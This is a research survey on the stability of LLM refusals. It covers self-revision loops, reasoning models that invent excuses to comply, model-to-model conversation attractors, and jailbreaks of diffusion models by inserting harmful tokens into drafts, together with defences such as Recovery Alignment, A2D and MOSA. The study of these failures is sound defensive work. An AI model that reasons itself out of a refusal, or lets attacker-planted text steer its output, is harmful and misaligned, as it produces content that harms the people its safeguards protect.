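In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used revision to produce training data for safer models. They took a model trained only to be helpful, gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, and had it critique and revise each answer four times. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The later gains are uncertain, since the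 researchers caution that high scores are less reliable. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

These results show that revision can repair harmful drafts when the model is told to remove harm. They provide little evidence about how often revision makes safe drafts harmful, because most of the starting drafts were already harmful.

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) followed the process for longer. As Zephyr-7B was repeatedly instructed to correct itself, the toxicity of its text fell and levelled off, on average within six rounds. On a multiple-choice test of jailbreak defence, the model reached its best score in the first round and kept it for the other four.

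The same researchers then inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8. A measure of toxicity in the model's activations jumped immediately, even though all the earlier instructions had been moral. The researchers describe the moral state as irreversible, but this result suggests that it is reversible, because the activations followed the latest instruction. Under hysteresis, the earlier moral instructions would have continued to protect the model.

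Revision can make answers more harmful when the model is given no instruction about safety. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) told Qwen2.5 models to give feedback on their previous response and update it, for up to 16 responses in all. They used 37 harmful prompts from one collection and 50 each in English and Korean from another. The attack success rate of the 3-billion-parameter model rose on every set, and changes from safe to harmful were almost twice as common as changes in the other direction. The model often justified its refusal at first, then complied in a later revision meant to improve the answer.

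The two-to-one ratio means the harmful share was rising, but most answers wouldn't necessarily end up harmful. Suppose 90 drafts are safe and 10 harmful, and in one round four safe drafts turn harmful while two harmful ones turn safe. The spoiling rate is 4.4% and the repair rate is 20%. If those rates held, the harmful share would level off at about 18%. A tester needs both rates, but the study's prompt sets are small for estimating them.

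When several copies of one small model revised their answers after reading each other's, harm still increased, though less than when one model worked alone. When the models came from different families, the group usually became about as safe as its safest member, and sometimes safer. In the double-well picture, another model's refusal would push the group towards safety, and a copy with the same weaknesses is less likely to refuse.

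Yang, Yi and colleagues note that an earlier study found that self-refinement improved defence, and suggest that their results differ because they gave no safety instructions. Other work supports this. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), asking for a safety check before the task lowered the rate of harmful responses for every model, and to below 5% for several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) had models pause to assess their own answers while writing them, and attack success fell almost steadily as the number of checks rose from one to eight. These checks may work by reminding the model about safety rather than by giving it more steps, but only an effect of the extra steps would support the claim that refinement itself leads to safety.

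To separate the model's own tendency toward safety from the effect of a safety instruction, a tester could have the model revise the same drafts for the same number of rounds, once with the safety instruction and once with a neutral one, such as a request to improve clarity. If the drafts return to safety only with the safety instruction, the model has no safe attractor under neutral revision, although the instruction may create one.

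### Models that reason their way out of a refusal

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers and can contradict its earlier sentences, so its conclusion may change several times within one response.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. On 313 undisguised harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions 60% to 95% of the time. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the written reasoning included an excuse for complying, such as an assumption that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction. In more than 85% of the cases with such an excuse, the model had recognised the request as harmful.

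A model can recognise harm without being about to refuse, so this sequence may not be the escape from a safe basin that it resembles. A model that complies with 90% of such requests may have been likely to comply from its first sentence. To check, one could stop the reasoning just after the model recognises the harm, continue it many times from that point, and compare the share of refusals with the share in runs from the start. A higher share after recognition would show that the model had moved towards refusal before the excuse appeared.

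Yong and Bach found that the excuses coincided with a change inside the model. In one example, activations related to harmfulness weakened after these sentences, while those related to compliance grew stronger. Strengthening the harmfulness signal at that point could restore refusals. Adding only 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training of one 7-billion-parameter model raised its refusal rate above 95%, so the failure is not an inevitable result of longer reasoning. Reasoning can also lead a model back to safety. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gives examples in which a model has second thoughts about possible misuse and refuses.

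### Recurring endings in conversations between models

Two copies of a model can also form a loop by replying to each other. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a "spiritual bliss" attractor in such conversations. Two copies with no assigned topic usually moved from greetings to discussing consciousness, then to expressing gratitude, and finally to spiritual phrases, emojis or near silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, every transcript contained the word "consciousness", about 96 times on average, and one contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

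The ending depended on how the conversation was set up. When the models could stop whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual stage. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, who work at Anthropic, said that a prompt could steer the conversation elsewhere, but that bliss was the default. A common explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's warmth. This accounts for the early turns, but not for why the later ones often become calm and nearly empty.

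*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same ending in four other models, each from a different developer: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their conversations turned spiritual or symbolic before the halfway point and stayed that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that assigned the conversations' phases.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and found that conversations started in a common region but moved to different regions depending on the model. The pattern persisted when they stopped assigning sides in the debate, and in repeated runs of some settings.

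One of their measures is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they treat values above 1 as a sign of separate basins. But that average squared distance equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio can never be below 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, so the plotted paths are better evidence of separation than the scores.

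When two different models talked, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's normal ending. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way on average and Claude Haiku only 27%. Each model keeps influencing the other throughout these conversations, so they don't show whether a model would return to its normal ending after a single disturbance. To test that, a tester could take a conversation between two copies of the same model, replace one message with text from another model, and let the copies continue.

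Most of this work concerns style and subject matter, but the system card has one result relevant to safety. In automated tests that gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of the conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, the model began by planning a covert online network and ended with short Zen-like phrases. A judge that saw only the last message would count this as a safe ending, although the harmful text was already in the transcript. A return to harmless text does not undo the effects of earlier outputs in a conversation or an agent's work.

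### How self-revision differs from denoising

Freezing might explain why a harmful passage survives in LLaDA, but not in a self-revision loop, where the model can change every word. The model may instead be copying the passage from the old draft in its prompt. A tester could measure this effect by comparing revisions made from the full draft with revisions made from only a short neutral summary of it.

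A masked diffusion model trains on the task it performs at every sampling step, but the usual training of a left-to-right model doesn't specify what should happen when a program feeds the model's answers back to it 15 times. There is therefore no general reason to expect that loop to settle on good answers. Developers can train models to revise well, but they still have to test what happens over many rounds.

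Finally, the instruction to revise is part of the context and affects every round. "Remove anything harmful" and "make this more helpful" define different maps, which may have different attractors even for the same model and request. An ordinary diffusion sampler needs no such instruction. A return rate from a self-revision loop therefore measures the model and the instruction together, and it cannot replace a test of the same model's behaviour under denoising.

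## Telling an attractor from other explanations

A high return rate shows that disturbed drafts are usually judged safe at the end, but it doesn't show that anything pulls them back. Four other explanations could also account for a high return rate. The sampler may have frozen the refusal in place. The network may be completing a text that already looks like a refusal. It may have recognised the request as harmful at the start, and that may have determined the rest of the output. Or the judge may be counting harmful answers as safe.

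### Four rival explanations

In an ordinary run, LLaDA cannot remove refusal words such as "I'm sorry" once it has written them, so they stay even if the network would not write them again after losing them. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that standard masked training doesn't teach the network to correct wrong tokens, or to keep right ones when others are wrong.

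*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) tracked tokens whose internal representation looked harmful when LLaDA wrote them. In runs where a jailbreak failed, 64% of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later, and 60% did after 96 steps. The tokens could not change, but a safer context could have changed their representations, and this hardly happened between 32 and 96 steps. Work from 2026 on several masked diffusion models found that their refusals depended on the sampler never revising the tokens it had written, which favours the frozen-token explanation.

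A refusal can also be stable because each refusal token is evidence that the text is a refusal, as in the earlier example with tokens worth half a nat each. If tokens are frozen, nothing restores this evidence after a disturbance. This explanation partly overlaps with the attractor explanation when tokens can be revised, because the network will tend to overwrite a stray harmful word in a draft that is mostly a refusal, much as the correct units in the four-unit network outweigh a wrong one. But the pull is towards whatever the draft mostly contains, so a mostly harmful draft would tend to stay harmful.

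Another possible explanation is that the network classifies the request once at the start, in which case the draft should hardly matter. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their input through the same layers several times. After one pass, a probe could already separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the models needed further passes to refuse reliably, so recognising harm is not enough to produce a refusal. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in LLaDA's unsafe runs, where a refusal word was the top prediction at some point in 98% of cases but the sampler wrote one in only 4%. If a model refuses a request in some runs and answers it in others, that also rules out the strictest version of this explanation, in which the request alone decides the outcome.

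Automatic judges can disagree so much that the choice of judge creates or hides a pattern. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on Dream under attack and scored the same answers with two automatic judges. One classified 33% as harmful and the other 84%. The defence had raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 11 to 537. Much of the text was therefore probably close to gibberish, which the two judges may have treated differently.

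### What each explanation predicts

The table applies to a request that the model refuses in about half of its runs, and a draft that was heading for a refusal. If the model nearly always refused the request, it would probably write a new refusal after losing the old one, whichever explanation was right.

| Test | Attractor | Frozen tokens | Evidence in the text | Request classified at the start | Judge or word list |
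|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few harmful tokens inserted | Draft nearly always returns, up to a threshold | Depends on how much refusal text is already in place | Each token lowers the log-odds, with no threshold | No effect | Return rate changes with the judge |
| Some refusal tokens removed | Refusal comes back | Chance of refusal falls towards its starting value | Chance falls in line with the evidence removed | No effect | Word list may report harm in a harmless answer |
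| More steps after a disturbance | Return rate rises | No change once the masks are full | Little change unless tokens are revisable | No effect | Rate may rise as the text becomes more fluent |
| Two nearby drafts, given more steps | Their return rates converge | Gap remains | Gap remains unless tokens are revisable | No gap to begin with | Labels may agree when the texts do not |
| Revisable instead of frozen tokens | Refusals at least as stable | Refusals less stable | Draft moves towards whatever it mostly contains | No effect | Any difference depends on the judge |
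| Hostile context added, then withdrawn | Draft recovers unless it has entered another basin | Harm persists in tokens written meanwhile | Harm persists in proportion to the text written meanwhile | No effect after the start | Result changes with the judge |

More than one explanation may be true of the same model. LLaDA's return rates fell from the first harmful token onwards. This pattern fits the evidence explanation better than a threshold or a single classification at the start, although frozen tokens may account for part of the fall.

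In the test with two nearby drafts, the gap between their average chances of a safe ending can't shrink during a run because of the martingale property, so the tester has to compare samplers that have different numbers of steps left. If the drafts end safely 90% and 60% of the time with ten steps left, and 90% and 85% of the time with forty, the extra steps have removed most of the difference.

The tester should also run pairs of identical drafts to see how often they diverge on their own. Rounding errors and the way a processor groups its work can make a model's outputs diverge even without deliberate randomness (*Chaos in reason*, 2026), and ordinary sampling adds much more variation. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini extend its own text for 30 steps and grouped the endings by similarity. About 35% of pairs of undisturbed runs ended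 in different groups.

Kaplanski's loops also illustrate the last row of the table. In one version, the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so an inserted passage eventually dropped out of the model's context. After a 400-token insertion, 36% of runs left their original group and were still outside it at the end, compared with about 50% when the program kept the whole history. Removing the passage therefore reduced its lasting effect but did not eliminate it. The remaining effect could be the model continuing from what it wrote while the passage was visible. Kaplanski does not present the groups as proof of attractors.

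Switching from LLaDA to DiffusionGemma changes the training and the type of noise as well as whether tokens are frozen or revisable, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of revision. Zheng and colleagues trained masked models to revise, then ran the same trained network with revision on and off. For the same number of network evaluations, revision raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 6.0 to 10.6 percentage points. In another comparison, accuracy was 19% without revision, 27% with revision allowed throughout, and 31% when the model could revise only after filling 90% of the response. Because the timing of revision affects results, a safety test should try several revision schedules before concluding that a low return rate comes from the network.

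### What would refute the attractor picture

The attractor claim fails for a given prompt and sampler if small disturbances persist even when the sampler can revise the tokens, no matter how many steps remain. It also fails if undisturbed refusals gradually turn into harmful answers under continued revision, because a system doesn't leave an attractor without being disturbed. Before rejecting the claim in either case, the tester should rule out a faulty judge and a poor revision schedule.

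Other failures would only weaken the claim. A low return rate with frozen tokens may mean that the sampler prevented the draft from recovering. If drafts recover from random tokens but not from fluent harmful text, the basin may be narrow in that direction. Changing the prompt changes the system, so a failure under a hostile prompt doesn't rule out an attractor under the ordinary one. If harmless answers recover as well as refusals, or a model without safety training recovers as well as a trained one, there may still be a pull, but it probably has little to do with safety.

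### The most telling controls

The first control is to disturb answers to harmless requests in the same way. Nearly all of these answers end up safe, so the tester has to check whether the draft returns to the kind of answer it was heading for. For example, the tester might overwrite eight tokens of a half-written recipe with part of a refusal. If recipes recover as often as refusals do, the model is probably just continuing whatever it was writing.

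*Sumi* (2026) suggests that this kind of stability can be very general. Its 7-billion-parameter random-token model, also called Sumi, can overwrite any token and has had no safety training. On 30 questions from each of four reasoning and coding tasks, the researchers gave the model up to seven extra passes over its finished answers. Between 58% and 100% of the extra steps overwrote at least one token, but at most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first version. Most changes switched one token to another and then back.

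That looks like an attractor at the level of individual tokens. But accuracy did not improve on any task, so the model returned to its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The same behaviour in a refusal would be weak evidence of a pull towards safety. These changes also came from the sampler's randomness, and deliberately inserting harmful text could have a different effect.

The next control is a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues inserted either a refusal sentence or a compliant one into a fully masked response, then let LLaDA and Dream fill in the rest. They tested the safety-trained models and their base versions. The table shows the share of endings that Llama Guard classified as safe, by the position of the inserted sentence.

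| Model | Sentence | None inserted | At the start | Halfway | Three quarters along |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | Refusal | 14% | 92% | 65% | 58% |
| LLaDA, base | Compliant | 14% | 5% | 14% | 11% |
| LLaDA, safety-trained | Compliant | 99% | 6% | 62% | 70% |
| Dream, base | Refusal | 34% | 89% | 51% | 40% |
| Dream, base | Compliant | 34% | 7% | 26% | 30% |
| Dream, safety-trained | Compliant | 98% | 26% | 95% | 95% |

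Freezing a single refusal sentence at the start raised the base LLaDA model's rate of safe endings from 14% to 92%. The judge also read the inserted sentence, which may have raised the figure, but the result shows that text completion and freezing can increase the rate substantially without any safety training. A tester who sees a trained model complete a partly written refusal therefore can't assume that the training created a basin.

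Safety training hardly helped LLaDA recover when a compliant sentence was inserted at the start of the response, with 6% safe endings after training and 5% before. When the sentence was inserted three quarters of the way through, the trained model ended safely 70% of the time and the base model 11%. This difference could come from a pull towards safety, but the trained model already favoured a safe ending by about 76 to 1 before the insertion. It also had room to write a refusal in front of the compliant sentence. To separate a pull from the earlier preference, a tester could compare how often the two models return to a safe ending on requests they normally refuse equally often.

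The third control inserts neutral text of the same length in the same positions to test whether the content of the disturbance matters. In Kaplanski's loops, 54% of runs ended in a different group from their undisturbed counterparts after receiving 200 tokens of on-topic text written to redirect the model. With neutral text, the figure was 22% to 26% across the sizes tested, no higher than for undisturbed pairs, so the content mattered.

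Kaplanski also separated the model's response from the tester's text. In loops where each new output replaces the old one, nearly every run appeared to switch groups when the program stored the inserted text as the new output. When the model saw the inserted text but the program stored only the model's reply, between 12% and 32% of runs switched. Harmful tokens frozen in a LLaDA draft raise the same problem because the tester supplied them. Scoring the model's own tokens separately would help to show how much of the effect comes from the model.

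### Checking the judge

Published figures for judge accuracy vary widely, largely because researchers test the judges on different kinds of answers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were safe answers that it called harmful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) used 240 answers, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. The human raters found 132 of them clear enough to classify as safe or harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of these (about 78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (about 77%).

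*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It collected human ratings of 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the raters agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper gives this share as 78%, apparently by mistake, since it also reports that ratings became less common towards the harmful end of the scale.) On a balanced selection of these answers, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The human raters saw no answers that the first judge had passed as safe, so the study provides little evidence about how often judges miss harm.

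Judge errors distort a return curve most when they differ between conditions. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the true return rate falls from 90% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 83% to 55%, which flattens the curve but still shows the drop. But if leftover refusal words in the disturbed drafts make the judge catch only 40% of harmful answers, the second measurement rises to 75%, and the basin looks much wider than it is. This could well happen, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

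Word lists also may not transfer from one model to another. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a list derived from Gemma's answers scored 0.97 on Gemma but 0.54 on Qwen. The best safeguard is to have people label a random sample from every condition, including answers that the automatic judge called safe, without telling them which drafts the tester disturbed. A second automatic judge takes less work and can reveal problems, but both judges may make the same mistake.

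Once the judge is reliable, curves for individual requests can help distinguish a barrier from accumulated evidence. In the earlier comparison curve without a barrier, four harmful tokens lowered the return rate from 98% to 87%. A barrier that these tokens can't overcome would keep the rate at about 98%. With 100 runs on one request, the standard error is about 3 points at most, which is usually small enough to tell the two apart. Repeating the curve with neutral text and with the base model would then show whether any threshold is specific to harmful text and to safety training.

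### A causal test on hallucinations

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used a similar approach to study factual errors in a left-to-right model, sampling 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. On 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct completions and at least two false ones (hallucinations). Since every completion of a prompt starts from the same text, differences between prompts can't explain why some are correct and others false. The same design would suit requests that a model refuses only some of the time.

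Akarlar then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the outcome changes. Each patch replaced the activations at one layer, just after the model had generated its first token. Akarlar patched in both directions between hallucinated and correct runs, with 24 trials per layer in each direction across eight prompts. At the most effective layers, patches corrupted 87.5% of correct runs and corrected 33.3% of hallucinated ones. Averaged over all 28 layers, the figures were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

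The asymmetry may just reflect how often the model is wrong. When Akarlar generated new completions without a patch, only 10.4% were correct. If a patch only made the model choose its answer again, it would make most correct runs wrong and correct few hallucinated ones. The controls can't rule this out because they tested only patches meant to correct hallucinations. Copying activations between two correct runs of the same prompt would show how often patching itself causes a hallucination.

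The evidence for correction is also uncertain. The best correction rate was higher than the unpatched rate, with a p-value of 0.025, but Akarlar had searched 28 layers for it without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The unpatched rate also seems low, since 32% of the original completions of the 27 prompts were correct, and even the eight prompts with the fewest correct completions averaged 16% correct.

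Akarlar also argues that leaving the hallucination basin takes sustained intervention, because the correction rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5% with a patch at one step to 33.3% with patches at four steps. But elsewhere the paper gives rates of 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% for a single patch at that layer, so the rate varies between repeated measurements by as much as the supposed effect of a longer intervention. A program classified the completions by searching for particular strings, so classification errors could also have contributed to these differences.

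The study also provides evidence on whether the model classifies the prompt at the start. A probe using activations from before the first generated token predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented people and things, −0.20 among prompts with a false premise, and 0.45 among factual prompts, and none of these was statistically significant. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of prompt. The model seems to represent this type early, but it does not determine how each run will end.

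The study shows that the first token often decides the answer. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model was correct if it began with "Naypyidaw" and wrong if it began with "Yangon". The model could not revise its first word, and that word was strong evidence for how the text should continue. These two facts explain the result without a basin of attraction. To justify the word "attractor", Akarlar would have to show that small changes to a run shrink as it continues.

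The term "attractor" is also hard to apply to left-to-right models. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that the state of such a model is its whole context, which grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. A claim about attractors in these models can only concern part of the state, such as the most recent tokens.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing directly for an attractor. It studies why a diffusion model falls into repetition when each step receives feedback from the previous prediction. The researchers captured 100 runs per random seed 85% of the way through generation. They then held the feedback rule fixed and tested whether repeated feedback settled at a fixed point and whether small changes around that point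 shrank. The results supported convergence, although the real rule changes during generation. DiffusionGemma also feeds its predictions back into the next step, so a tester could adapt this method to see whether small changes to a refusal shrink.

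## Making safe answers more stable, and checking the result

If a model's drafts don't recover from harmful text, retraining the network or changing the sampler can raise the return rate. Making the model refuse more requests of every kind can also raise it, but this leaves the model less useful and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Why ordinary safety training neglects recovery

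Safety training for a masked model normally starts from a fully masked draft. The chance of harm from that start is an average over the drafts the model might pass through, weighted by how often it reaches them. Suppose a model writes a half-compliant draft in one run out of 10,000 and always ends harmfully from there. Fixing this would lower the overall rate of harm by only 0.01 percentage points, and 20,000 practice runs would contain about two such drafts. Training therefore gives the model almost no practice at recovering, yet someone who inserts harmful text can put it in that position every time. Yamabe and Sakuma use an inequality to make the same point, that a harmful answer can be very unlikely from a fully masked start and still be likely once part of it is in the draft.

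Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how far into generation the effect of safety training lasts. They took the base LLaDA model's harmful answers to 150 requests and filled them in one token at a time. At each step, they compared the safety-trained model's prediction for the next token with the base model's. The predictions differed strongly for the first few steps but soon became more similar, whether the tokens were filled in from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Once enough of a harmful answer is in place, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

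### Recovery Alignment

Yamabe and Sakuma's remedy, Recovery Alignment, makes the model practise on contaminated drafts. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Take a request and its response from BeaverTails, a collection of about 30,000 harmful and harmless pairs.
2. Keep about t of the response's 128 tokens and mask the rest, as if the sampler had reached step t.
3. Have the model finish the draft several times.
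4. Score each finished answer with a reward model, a separate network that rates safety and usefulness.
5. Adjust the network so that answers with above-average scores become more likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

The fifth step needs the probability of each answer, which is hard to compute exactly because the sampler could have filled the masks in a huge number of orders. The method instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the whole answer in a single prediction from the contaminated draft.

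The difficulty rises during training. At training step s out of S, the draft comes from generation step

t = ⌊t_min + (s/S)(t_max − t_min)⌋.

If t rises steadily from 0 to 64 over 2,500 training steps, for example, the model trains on drafts with about 16 given tokens after 625 steps and about 32 after 1,250. Keeping t fixed worked poorly, because the model never saw the harder drafts when t was small and could rarely produce a safe answer to learn from when it was large. Drawing t at random worked better, but not as well as increasing it steadily. When the maximum t was too high, the model learned to earn reward with meaningless text.

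The table shows the results on LLaDA, as judged by GPT-4o. The control version had the same training but always started from a fully masked draft. Each gain is the increase in the log-odds of a safe ending over the original LLaDA.

| Harmful tokens in the draft | Harmful answers, control | Gain, control | Harmful answers, Recovery Alignment | Gain, Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2 | 0% | – |
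| 1 | 7% | 1.0 | 0% | – |
| 4 | 22% | 1.0 | 1% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 49% | 0.8 | 3% | 4.3 |
| 16 | 77% | 0.9 | 8% | 4.5 |
| 32 | 92% | 0.9 | 51% | 3.3 |

If we count a draft as inside the basin when its return rate is at least 80%, the original LLaDA's basin included drafts with one harmful token but not four. After Recovery Alignment, it included drafts with 16 but not 32. The control version's basin also excluded drafts with four, so the gain came from practice on contaminated drafts.

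The percentages now have the threshold shape expected of a basin, staying near zero and then rising sharply. The log-odds are less clear evidence of one. They fall from 4.3 with four harmful tokens to 3.5 with eight, 2.4 with 16 and 0.0 with 32. That is a fairly steady drop of 0.13 to 0.21 per added token, without the sudden fall that a barrier would produce. As with the original model, though, the average could hide sharp thresholds for individual requests.

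The gains we can calculate are all between 3.3 and 4.5 nats, so the new curve is roughly the old one raised by four nats. It may still fall steeply at the first harmful token. The table couldn't show this because none of the 300 answers was harmful with either zero or one harmful token. Recovery Alignment clearly made safe endings more likely from contaminated drafts, but a general increase in the tendency to refuse could produce a similar curve.

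The method also worked on MMaDA, which originally gave harmful answers to 80% of requests even without a disturbance. After training, the rate was 3% with no harmful tokens in the draft and 16% with eight, compared with 2% and 49% for the control version. The size of the effect under the largest disturbance is uncertain because it depends on the judge. With 32 harmful tokens in LLaDA's draft, GPT-4o classed 51% of the answers as harmful, Llama Guard 28%, and the phrase list 14%.

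Average accuracy on 11 tests of general ability barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.6%, but some individual scores changed more. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, rose from 47.6% to 53.4%. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, a difference of eight problems that could be chance.

Recovery Alignment gave uneven protection against attacks through the prompt. On LLaDA, it lowered the success rates of three such attacks from 44% to 10%, from 81% to 45%, and from 93% to 72%. The third attack disguises the request, and the control version already lowered its success rate to 76%, so practice on contaminated drafts added very little. On MMaDA, the same attack's success rate rose slightly after training, from 79% to 82%. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the training fails when the harm isn't visible in the wording of the response.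 The model would then not recognise the draft as harmful, so it couldn't recover from it.

### Training a model to stop

A2D, Jeung and colleagues' method, trains the network to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position of a harmful answer. If a harmful answer has eight tokens and training masks three of them, the correct prediction for all three is the end-of-text token. For safe answers, the network learns to restore the original words as usual. Training draws the masking rate at random, so the drafts range from nearly blank to nearly complete. Unlike Recovery Alignment, A2D doesn't need to generate answers during training.

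On 160 requests from HarmBench, A2D reduced the average attack success rate across five kinds of test from 60% to 7% on LLaDA and from 40% to 3% on Dream. The largest improvement was against an attack that writes harmful text into the starting draft, whose success rate fell from 83% to 1% on LLaDA and from 84% to zero on Dream. Jeung and colleagues also masked a single sentence in an otherwise complete harmful answer. Models with A2D almost never filled in the missing content, while Dream with any of the other methods they tested did so more than 60% of the time.

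These results look better than Recovery Alignment's. On JailbreakBench requests, the same attack on LLaDA's starting draft succeeded 1% of the time after A2D and 36% after Recovery Alignment, although the two studies used different test procedures. But a model trained with Recovery Alignment has to write a safe answer around frozen harmful words, which becomes nearly impossible when there are many of them, while a model trained with A2D only has to stop adding to them. In the test with one missing sentence, the rest of the harmful answer is still there when the model stops.

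A2D therefore creates a new stable ending, but stopping doesn't count toward the return rate, which requires the finished text to be safe. For a developer, stopping may be just as good as a return to safety if the harmful words came from an attacker who already had them, but it is less satisfactory if the model wrote them. A tester should count stopped answers separately from refusals and harmless answers.

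### Training the middle of the answer

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) proposes MOSA, which trains LLaDA to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of its response to a harmful request. Each training step takes one refusal sentence and one harmful sentence from prepared lists, tries each at every position in this window, and uses its highest log-probability as its score. The reward is the refusal's score minus the harmful sentence's score, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The reward levelled off at around 15 to 18. At 16, the refusal is about nine million times as probable as the harmful sentence when each is at its most probable position.

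The refusal sentences end with an end-of-text token, so the answer should stop soon even if an attacker controls its opening. Against eight prompt-based attacks using AdvBench requests, MOSA lowered success rates from 65–80% to 4–14%, as scored by the researchers' own judge. Applying the same training to the start of the response left success rates at 22–36%. Accuracy in mathematics, general knowledge and programming fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

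The case for focusing on the middle of the response is weaker. Xie and colleagues inserted phrases at five positions in LLaDA's response and found that later positions led to more harmful answers. But they used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that continue a procedure later on, so the wording changed along with the position. Wang and colleagues inserted the same compliant sentence at every position and found that it did the most damage at the start.

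Yamabe and Sakuma's tests also show that MOSA does little to improve recovery. They trained LLaDA with MOSA on different data from the original and then inserted harmful tokens into its drafts. The share of harmful answers rose from zero with no inserted tokens to 6%, 24%, 46%, 80% and 95% as the number of tokens increased from one to 32. The control version of Recovery Alignment had almost the same curve, which isn't surprising, since MOSA also trains from a fully masked draft. MOSA might do better with its original training data, but a model can evidently become much more resistant to attacks through the prompt and still have a narrow basin.

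Some of MOSA's successes may also come from broken text. Xie and colleagues describe answers to attacks that begin without refusing, then reach the trained refusal in the middle and become "quirky and incoherent". Such an answer isn't useful to an attacker, but the model hasn't recovered a safe answer either.

### Changing how the sampler works

Other defences leave the network's weights alone and change what happens during generation. DiffuGuard, from Li and colleagues, combines two changes. The first adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep. Each prediction gets the score

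(1 − α) × confidence + α × R,

where R is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sampler keeps the predictions with the highest scores. The weight α starts at α₀ and falls in a straight line to zero at the last step, so the randomness is greatest when early tokens are being chosen.

In the earlier example, where a compliant word at 60% always beat a refusal word at 55%, the sampler would now keep the refusal word 45% of the time with α at 0.5, and 15% of the time with α at 0.1. The randomness doesn't specifically favour safety, so the same rule would sometimes discard a refusal word that had the higher confidence.

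The second change checks each block of text for signs of an attack. It compares the network's average activations for the request alone with those for the full input, including any adversarial text. If they differ a lot, the sampler masks part of the unsafe block again and lowers the probability of the harmful tokens when refilling it. This requires separating the request from the text around it, which is probably easier when the adversarial text is in the draft than when it is in the prompt. Across four models and six attacks, DiffuGuard reduced the attacks' average success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%.

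Wang and colleagues' method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), acts when a refusal seems likely but the sampler hasn't yet written it. Early in generation, it checks the masked positions near the start of the response. The sampler writes the most likely refusal token at a position if refusal tokens there have enough probability, lead compliance tokens by a set margin, and include one of the top predictions for three steps in a row. The method involves no training, although the paper's title refers to safety alignment across denoising steps.

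The improvements were modest. On HarmBench, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29% to 23% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5% for Dream. When an attack also altered the starting draft, the rate fell from 41% to 34% for LLaDA and from 27% to 13% for Dream. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, LLaDA's rate rose from 1.28% to 1.60%, a difference of about one answer. Accuracy on school mathematics and news classification hardly changed, but those tasks give a model little reason to refuse, so they wouldn't show whether RAEC also makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

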